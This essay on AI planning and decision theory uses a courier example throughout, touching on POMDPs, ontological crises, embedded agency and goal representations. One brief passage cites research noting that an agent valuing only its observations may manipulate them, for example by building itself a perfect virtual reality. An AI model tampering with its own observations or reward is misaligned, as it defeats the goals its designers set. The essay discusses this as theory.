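| 8, the lower number | Yes | Goes through A or B, and may disturb 10 people |
| 9, the average | No | Goes through C, which takes 10 minutes |
| 10, the higher number | No | Goes through C, which takes 10 minutes |

None of these reliably gives the right answer, which is to go through B. One remedy is to group states only if they also have the same number of people, which separates A from B. But each further value can split the groups again, until merging saves little. Alternatively, the planner can use the merged map only for estimates and search the real streets. If the merged map records the lower number of people, the planner never wrongly excludes a route, and the search still rejects A when it gets there. Planning on the merged map alone is risky, especially if somebody made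 it for a courier who cared only about time. People who simplify a maze before planning take a similar risk.

### Planning in large steps

A planner can group actions as well as states. At the dock, "move container 57 to location 5" can be a single step in a rough plan. The planner then works out how to uncover the container, lift it, load it and drive it there. A task that needs 30 decisions with two options each has over a billion possible sequences. If the planner divides the task into six stages of five decisions and already knows where each stage should end, it considers only 6 × 2⁵ = 192 five-decision sequences.

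The saving depends on choosing good places to divide the task. If container 57 is under 40 others and there is no room to put them, the rough plan can't work and the planner has to make another. Bylander cites tests by Bacchus and Yang for problems where every rough plan can be completed, a property called *downward refinement*. Even then, the result may not be optimal. The best plan for containers 57 and 58 may be to carry one out and the other back on the same trip, but a planner that treats the two jobs separately will miss it.

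A large step also needs its own description, including how long it takes and what it costs. If the description of "drive from S to G" gives only a time of 8 minutes, it again leaves out the difference between A and B.

### Not knowing the current state

So far the agent has known which state it is in. If it has only imperfect observations, its problem is a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP. The agent then plans with a *belief state*, which *Quantum partially observable Markov decision processes* (2014) defines as a probability distribution over the states of the world.

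Suppose the travel times are the original ones, but the courier thinks the street from A to G has a 30% chance of being blocked. If it is blocked, the trip through A takes 20 minutes instead of 4. The average for A is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 20 = 8.8 minutes, so the trip through B is better at 8. The courier can also take a minute to listen to a traffic report that is right 80% of the time.

- **The report says the street is open,** which has a probability of 0.62. The chance of a blockage falls to about 10%, and A takes 5.5 minutes on average.
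- **The report says it is blocked,** which has a probability of 0.38. The chance rises to 63%, and the courier takes B.

Listening first takes 1 + 0.62 × 5.55 + 0.38 × 8 ≈ 7.5 minutes on average, which is faster than setting out straight away. The report doesn't change the streets, and a planner that only considered the courier's location would never choose to listen to it.

The map has only two versions, but the chance of a blockage can be any number from 0 to 1, so there are infinitely many belief states. The courier can reach only some of them from a given start, but each new observation can multiply the number of reachable states. Researchers call this exponential growth the *curse of history*.

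Partial observability can make planning hard even when all the states are listed. Planning for an ordinary MDP with at most K states, K actions and K steps takes time at most proportional to K⁴, according to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026). But Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that exact planning for POMDPs is PSPACE-hard, even if all the states are listed and the state fully determines the observation. The 2026 paper covers a class of POMDPs in which, roughly, the agent can work out the state from what it observes. Planning for these takes quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

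Some of these problems are *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm can always give the right answer, however long it runs. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* proves this for the question of whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold, when there is no fixed limit on the number of steps and the agent has only probabilistic information about the state. It is also undecidable whether some policy in an infinite-horizon POMDP can achieve a given total reward, with or without discounting, or a given average reward.

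In classical planning, a search can stop once it has seen every state, because returning to a state never helps. Belief states may never repeat, so a longer plan might always do slightly better, and the search may never be able to stop safely. Limiting the number of steps makes the problem decidable, because there are then finitely many plans to check. With discounting, a planner can compute the best value to any desired accuracy, because rewards far in the future add little to it, but it can't always decide whether that value reaches an exact threshold.

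It can also help to ask a simpler question, such as whether some policy can reach a goal state. This is decidable because the agent only has to track which states are possible, not how likely each one is. With n states, there are 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty sets of possible states, a large but finite number. *Revelations* (2024) identifies classes of POMDPs where a similar approach works for many more kinds of goals, though small changes to these classes make the problem undecidable again.

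### Sampling possible futures

Many practical planners use samples instead of trying to cover all the states or beliefs. They pick a possible current state at random according to the agent's belief, simulate what might happen under some policy, and average the results over many runs. The accuracy depends on the number of runs and on how much the results vary, but not directly on the number of states. In the first section's example, where a diversion sends the courier to B one time in ten, the trip takes 4.2 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 0.6. After 100 simulated trips, the typical error in the average is 0.06 minutes. The error would be the same on a map with 10²⁷⁷ places if the trip times varied as much.

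After evaluating one policy, the agent still has to find a good one. A planner that tries three actions at each step and samples ten results of each has to simulate 30⁵, or about 24 million, futures to look five steps ahead. This number doesn't depend on how many states there are, but each further step multiplies it by 30. Such planners therefore need a heuristic to decide which actions are worth simulating.

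Rare disasters are another problem. Suppose again that each street carries a one-in-a-million risk of killing a pedestrian, and that the courier counts a death as 10 million minutes, so the risk should add 20 minutes to the planner's estimate for a delivery. In 10,000 simulated deliveries, there is about a 98% chance of no accident, in which case the planner adds nothing for the risk. If one accident happens, the planner adds 1,000 minutes. The estimate is correct on average, but the amount added is almost never close to 20 minutes.

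A designer can fix this by making accidents 1,000 times as likely in the simulation and counting each one as a thousandth of a death. About 20 accidents then happen in 10,000 runs, each adding 1 minute to the average, so the estimate usually falls between 15 and 25. But the designer has to know which rare events to look for, and the simulation can't produce an event that its rules don't include.

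## What happens when the agent does not know what the states are?

Like a simulation, a search can't find anything its rules leave out. Suppose again that the courier wants the quickest route that disturbs at most 8 people. On the courier's map this is S→B→G, which takes 8 minutes. But the city has just opened a street from D to G that takes 5 minutes and disturbs only one person, so S→D→G would take 6. Because the new street isn't on the map, even an exhaustive search would return S→B→G, and a faster computer would only return it sooner. With the 477 blocks, by contrast, more computing power lets a planner examine more of the possible towers.

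### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage saw this limit when he extended the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in 1954 to agents that don't start with known probabilities. If an agent's choices meet Savage's axioms, it acts as if it had a probability for every state and a utility for every outcome, and maximised expected utility, but somebody has to list the states first. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) recalls that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a *small world*, his own term.

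Savage explained the idea with two proverbs, which his son quotes in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020). The theory follows "Look before you leap", and the opposite approach is to cross a bridge when you come to it. In *Making decisions in large worlds*, Binmore defines a small world as one where it is always feasible to look before leaping. A large world has some bridges that nobody can cross in advance.

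The restriction matters because the axioms only require an agent's choices to be consistent with each other, and an agent can be consistent while its beliefs are inaccurate. On Binmore's reading, Savage expected people to start with snap judgements, work out what they would believe after each piece of news they might receive, and revise their judgements until everything agreed. Savage revised his own judgements this way after his answers to Maurice Allais's questions about gambles proved inconsistent. But nobody can finish the process without knowing what news is possible. In a game this is known almost by definition, but in science it isn't. Binmore remarks that nobody would argue that Newton should have explored the possibility that a photon might be in two places at once.

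Binmore thinks that an agent should reconsider when something unforeseen happens, and that any of its beliefs may then change. Bayes' rule doesn't describe this, because it removes the listed states that the news rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest, but never adds a state.

### When a goal loses its meaning

Learning can also remove the states that a goal refers to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. In the paper's example, an agent has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, and its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, where atoms are no longer clearly defined objects. The new model predicts the world better, but the agent's utility function no longer applies to it.

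One way to avoid the crisis is to define utility over the agent's observations, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent usually care about the world, and the agent may be able to manipulate what it observes. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* gives the example of a machine that values only its observations and so wants to build itself a perfect virtual reality.

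De Blanc's method translates the utility function from the old model to the new one. Both models have a finite number of hidden states, and the agent has the same actions and sensors in each. For every action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one.

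1. The method looks for a map φ that matches each new state with a probability distribution over old states, and a second map φ⁻¹ in the other direction. (The second map need not be an exact inverse.)
2. It tests how well each model can simulate the other. To predict an action in the new model, it translates the current state into the old model, applies the action there and translates the result back. The prediction φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ, and likewise in the other direction.
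3. It also compares observations, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.
4. It adds up the errors and adjusts both maps to make the total as small as possible. The measure of error is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is 0 if two probability distributions are the same and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other.
5. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states that φ matches with it.

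De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. The best of ten runs gave the following matches. The last column shows what would have happened if the agent had wanted to stand at the second location from the left.

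| New location | Matching old location | Utility, goal at the right end | Utility, goal at old location 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. With the other goal, it would go to location 2. That is right if the goal meant "one step from the left end", but less clearly right if it meant "a third of the way along". The old model didn't distinguish the two, so comparing the models can't reveal which one somebody intended.

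De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method can also preserve a goal that the agent should give up. Suppose somebody wants to keep a ghost in the attic happy and believes that it knocks when it is cold. They then learn that the noise comes from cold pipes. In both models, heating the attic stops the knocking, so the method would match "the ghost is happy" with "the pipes are warm". The person would go on heating the attic to keep the pipes warm, although most people would turn the heating off.

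People seem to get through many changes of model without a crisis. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, suggest this is because everything people value belongs to high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs. The courier can go on delivering parcels to G whatever physicists discover about atoms. Relying on high-level models doesn't help when the high-level object disappears, as the ghost did. The translation problem also arises between two agents in the same world, because they usually have different models. *Values* describes AI alignment as a case of this problem, since people and an AI system will not divide up the world in the same way.

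### An agent inside the world it models

An agent can handle a missing state by considering every possible model from the start. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. AIXI drops the programs that its observations contradict and chooses the action with the highest expected reward under the remaining programs. Some of these programs include the new street from D to G, so nobody has to add it to a map.

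However, no computer can run AIXI, and it assumes that the agent is outside its environment. Demski and Garrabrant compare such an agent to somebody playing a video game who can hold the entire game in their head. A real agent is part of its environment and smaller than it. A complete model of the environment would have to include a complete model of the agent, which would already be as big as the agent.

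An agent that doesn't know what the states are can't assume that the truth is among its hypotheses. Its predictions may still be fairly good. If a hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/8, a Bayesian agent's total prediction error, measured by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, never exceeds that of the hypothesis by more than log₂ 8 = 3 bits. But its beliefs may never settle. Suppose the courier thinks that a street is clear on either 25% or 75% of days, and it is really clear on 50%. Each clear day multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by 3, and each blocked day divides them by 3. If the courier starts with even odds, five more clear days than blocked ones make the odds 243 to 1 in favour of 75%. Enough blocked days later make the courier equally sure of 25%, and its beliefs keep swinging between the two for ever. The known guarantees for AIXI's actions, as opposed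 to its predictions, all assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses.

Another problem is that a model can affect what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction, while the builders read each version and build something else, so every definite map is wrong. The usual solution in game theory is to randomise, as when each player of rock-paper-scissors makes each move with probability 1/3. General versions of this solution exist for agents that reason about each other, but they again assume unlimited computing power.

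The state graph becomes harder to interpret if the agent is part of it. A planner compares edges, including those for actions it won't take. If an agent knows its own program well enough to be certain that it won't take action B, the probability of any result given B is 0/0, which is undefined. An agent that searches for proofs can choose badly because of this. Offered $5 or $10, it may prove that if it takes the $10 it will get nothing, and so take the $5. The statement it proved is then true, because it didn't take the $10 and in logic a false assumption implies anything. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) sets out to prove that such failures occur in a variant of AIXI that treats its own actions as part of what it predicts.

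The courier can ignore most of this, since a useful street map doesn't need to include the courier's brain. But leaving the agent out is a simplification that can fail. If planning takes a minute, the courier arrives a minute later, and if thousands of drivers follow the same navigation program, its recommendation can cause a traffic jam that slows the route. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an ideal can be useful even if nobody can run it. They object to AIXI because they think it leaves out problems that every real agent has.

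### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

Not having thought of a possibility is different from thinking it unlikely. A courier who believes a street has a 30% chance of being blocked can plan for that, but one who has never thought of floods has no probability for a flood, not even 0, and will not take a route on higher ground in case of one.

In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a formal model of this, called *reverse Bayesianism*. They start with the actions and outcomes the agent knows about. A state specifies which outcome each action would have, so n actions and m outcomes give mⁿ states. If the courier can go through A or B, and each route is either open or blocked, there are 2² = 4 states. If the courier then learns that routes can also be flooded, there are three outcomes and 3² = 9 states. If the courier instead learns of a ferry that may or may not be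 running, there are three actions and 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits into one where the ferry is running and one where it isn't.

When the list grows, the agent keeps the relative probabilities of the old states. Suppose the courier thinks the routes are independent, with a 70% chance that A is open and a 90% chance that B is open, and gives the new states with floods a total probability of 10%.

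| State | Before hearing about floods | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both routes open | 0.63 | 0.567 |
| Only A open | 0.07 | 0.063 |
| Only B open | 0.27 | 0.243 |
| Both blocked | 0.03 | 0.027 |
| At least one flooded (five states) | Not considered | 0.1 |

"Both routes open" is still nine times as likely as "only A open", and the courier can now choose by expected utility over the longer list. But the rule gives no reason to assign the floods 0.1 rather than 0.01, and keeping the old ratios isn't always sensible. If A lies beside the river, hearing about floods may also make the courier realise that high water caused many of A's past closures, and that A will be much more reliable in a dry spell. Binmore has this kind of reconsideration in mind.

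In a later version, Karni and Vierø added an outcome that means "none of the above". An agent can give this outcome a probability and a utility, which lets it be cautious or curious about unfamiliar actions. It still can't prepare a specific response to an outcome it hasn't thought of.

### Can anyone list the uses of a screwdriver?

Karni and Vierø's agent can at least list everything it knows about. In 2022, Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued that some kinds of possibilities can't be listed completely. Their argument concerns *affordances*, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent with goals. Kauffman often illustrates the argument with a screwdriver.

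1. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape off putty, and there is no definite number of further uses.
2. The uses have no natural order, and one can't deduce a new use from the old ones. That a screwdriver turns screws doesn't imply that it can wedge a door.
3. No algorithm can therefore list them all.
4. An algorithm works within a set of possibilities that somebody has defined in advance, while organisms keep finding new uses for things. So a machine that only follows an algorithm can't do what organisms do.

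The strongest reply is that a planner doesn't need a list of each tool's uses. To open the tin, it can look for something thin enough to fit under the lid and stiff enough to lift it. The screwdriver qualifies even if "opens tins" appears nowhere in the planner's model. Planners such as STRIPS likewise reach states that nobody has listed.

Step 3 is also doubtful as it stands. Any English description of a use is a finite string of letters, so a simple program that prints all such strings, shortest first, would eventually print every description, along with a lot of nonsense. The hard part is recognising which descriptions would work, because that takes knowledge of the world or an experiment.

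Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could answer that a new use for an object may depend on a property that the planner's model leaves out. If the model doesn't include electricity, the planner can't infer that a screwdriver might complete a circuit. This is correct, and no fixed model of ordinary size will anticipate every use. But a program can revise its model after an unexpected spark, as a person can. To show that no algorithm could make the same discoveries as an organism, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman would need to show that organisms do something that can't be computed, and the screwdriver example doesn't show this.

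### Letting the goal define the states

All four problems arise for an agent that first lists the states and then values them. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon start with the goal instead, and the goal determines which differences matter. They take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group different objects under one concept because the objects serve the same purpose. To a thirsty person, anything one can drink from is a cup. Amir, Niv and Langdon set out an earlier version in *States as goal-directed concepts* (2023).

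An *experience* in this theory is a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal ranks probability distributions over experiences. Distributions that are equally good for the goal form one *telic state*. If somebody only wants to walk to the park, all six routes there belong to the same telic state. If they also want coffee on the way, the routes divide into those that pass the café and those that don't. (As in the maze experiments by Ho and colleagues, whatever makes no difference to the goal drops out.)

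To choose actions, the agent compares the experiences its policy produces with the nearest distribution in the telic state it wants to reach. The measure is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the courier wants at least half of all deliveries to go through C but currently takes that route one time in ten. The nearest suitable distribution takes it half the time, and the distance is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.51.

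Taking C 30% of the time reduces the distance to 0.09, and taking it half the time reduces it to 0. The agent can therefore improve its policy in small steps. If the desired telic state is too far to reach in steps of limited size, another algorithm adds an intermediate telic state. Amir and colleagues compare this to the opening of a chess game, where "develop the pieces" gives a player more guidance than "checkmate the king".

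Grouping experiences into telic states removes the need for a list of states, but the agent still needs a list of possible observations and actions, and the theory assumes a fixed model of how the environment responds. A courier with such a goal would be no more likely to find the street from D to G. A telic state also discards information that a full description would keep, so it may lack the Markov property. If the goal changes, the agent has to group its experiences again. The theory can represent maximising expected reward as a goal, so it restricts preferences less than it may seem to. The agent still searches when it plans. Amir and colleagues propose that it simulates sequences of experiences and checks which telic states they are likely to lead to.

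When states are tied to the goal, the way an agent divides its options can also reflect what it values. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes Masha, who grew up as a religious Jew and is now an atheist. She no longer believes that keeping meat and dairy apart matters, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" rather than "spicy or mild?", and this can change what she eats. Aronowitz argues that part of what Masha values is in this division of the options, even though she would deny it. Someone who looked only at how Masha rates each meal would miss this, and so would a designer who gave an agent a new reward but left it with categories from an old task.

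### Goals as small programs

A goal can also be a program that scores what happens. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent single-player games in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys, then translated 98 of the games by hand into a language based on PDDL. The program for a simple throwing game, for example, checks for three things in order.

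1. The player holds a ball.
2. The ball moves while the player isn't holding it.
3. The ball ends up in the bin.

The program then gives a point for each successful throw. It applies to any ball and any sequence of events in which these conditions make sense, so nobody has to list the possible arrangements of the room. Goals that depend on the past are also easy to write down. For example, one man set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. A program for this goal only needs to record which spaces he has used, so nobody has to list every combination of used spaces.

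The players reused a few parts in many ways. The five most common structures made up 47.5% of all occurrences, while half of the 126 structures appeared only once. This suggests that people can invent new goals by recombining familiar conditions, without already having a value for every possible outcome.

These programs are utility functions over sequences of events, written in a compact form, so they lose very little generality for goals that their vocabulary covers. They can't express goals that fall outside it, and Davidson and colleagues don't know how to write a program for a goal such as doing well in school. Their data are also weak evidence about vague goals, because the instructions required a scoring system and the researchers left out games that were unclear or too complex to model.

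An agent given such a program must still find suitable actions by search, learning or practice, as with any test for solutions. Davidson and colleagues used search to invent new games. Their model changes and recombines existing programs and keeps those that score well on a learned measure of how human-like they seem. A hundred people rated some of the resulting games. Those of the same general type as a human-made game got ratings similar to those of the human-made games, while more unusual ones were rated 1.2 to 1.4 points less human-like on a five-point scale.

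### Models of how things should be

The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests in *On Goal-Models* (2026) that a goal may be the same sort of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. He calls this a *goal-model*. He describes utility functions as "global but shallow" because they score every possible world, but usually by a few simple features, such as how much people consume. Goal-models, by contrast, are "local but deep". For example, an architect may have a detailed idea of how the parts of a cathedral should fit together, but be unable to say how good a very different cathedral would be.

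Near the goal, the agent notices where things differ from the model and corrects them. For example, the architect sees that an arch is too heavy for the nave and changes it. This approach gives the agent no way to compare outcomes far from the ideal, or to decide between a 30% chance of one cathedral and a 60% chance of another. Ngo thinks these may be the wrong questions for great artists, because such artists won't compromise. That argument is less convincing for a builder with a fixed budget, who has to choose what to leave out.

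An agent far from its goal still needs to search. A student who wants to run a large company can't get there just by correcting small errors, and must first choose between plans. Ngo suggests that the criteria for this choice come from another kind of correction, in which people keep their lives consistent with an idea of who they are. He calls the whole proposal "inchoate", partly because he doesn't know exactly what a world model is.

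A comment on the post describes a simpler system that already works somewhat like this. It learns to predict how a game continues, then takes the action it would predict if the player were going to win. It has no utility function and needs little computation, but it can mistake a correlation for a cause. Suppose the records of past deliveries include umbrellas but not the weather, and couriers with umbrellas usually arrived late because of the rain. A system that predicts the actions of a punctual courier will leave the umbrella at home. Its choices also depend on how it expects to act later, and according to the comment, fully correcting this amounts to searching the tree of possible futures.

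Another comment proposes that goal-models could help with ontological crises, because a model of how an agent's values fit together might help repair those values when one part fails. In the attic example, the person may have wanted the ghost to be happy because they care about anything that can suffer. Pipes can't suffer, so the person would drop the goal rather than transfer it to the pipes. Nobody has yet turned this suggestion into a method like de Blanc's.

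### Steering towards a target

The architect who corrects an arch is using feedback, which doesn't require a plan. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Demski distinguishes two processes that people often call optimisation. *Selection*, as in a search algorithm, tries many candidates, evaluates each and returns a good one. *Control*, as in a thermostat, follows a single path through the world, where every step has real consequences and can't be undone. A guided missile may have a simple model of its target's position, but it probably calculates each correction from a formula without comparing alternatives.

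A controller needs a measurement and a rule for reducing the error, but no list of states. Suppose a courier without a map always takes the permitted street whose far end is closest to G in a straight line. At D, this courier sees the new street to G and takes it. But at S, with A ruled out because of the disturbance, B is 4 minutes from G in a straight line, while C and D are both 5. The courier goes through B and takes 8 minutes, because the quicker route starts by leading away from the goal. Unlike an agent with a utility function, this courier cannot accept a loss now for a larger gain later.

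More capable controllers often have search inside them. A chess program is a controller because it plays each game only once, but it chooses each move by examining many continuations. A good search algorithm also has a control problem, because every evaluation takes time and it has to decide what to examine next. Demski thinks the distinction between search and control may be between two ways of analysing a system rather than two types of system. For example, we can ask how a chess program picks a move or how well it does in the actual game.

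Combining the two also lets the courier deal with an incomplete map. The courier plans a route, drives, looks at the streets, adds any that are missing and plans again. After one visit to D, the same search that used to return B now returns S→D→G. But the old map gives no reason to visit D. If the courier goes to look and finds a street like the new one, each delivery takes 6 minutes instead of 8. If there is no such street, the loop back to S wastes 4 minutes. For a single delivery, looking is worthwhile only if the chance of finding such a street is above 2/3. Over 100 deliveries, a chance of 2% is enough. The courier can do this calculation only after thinking that such a street might exist, and the map doesn't show how likely that is.
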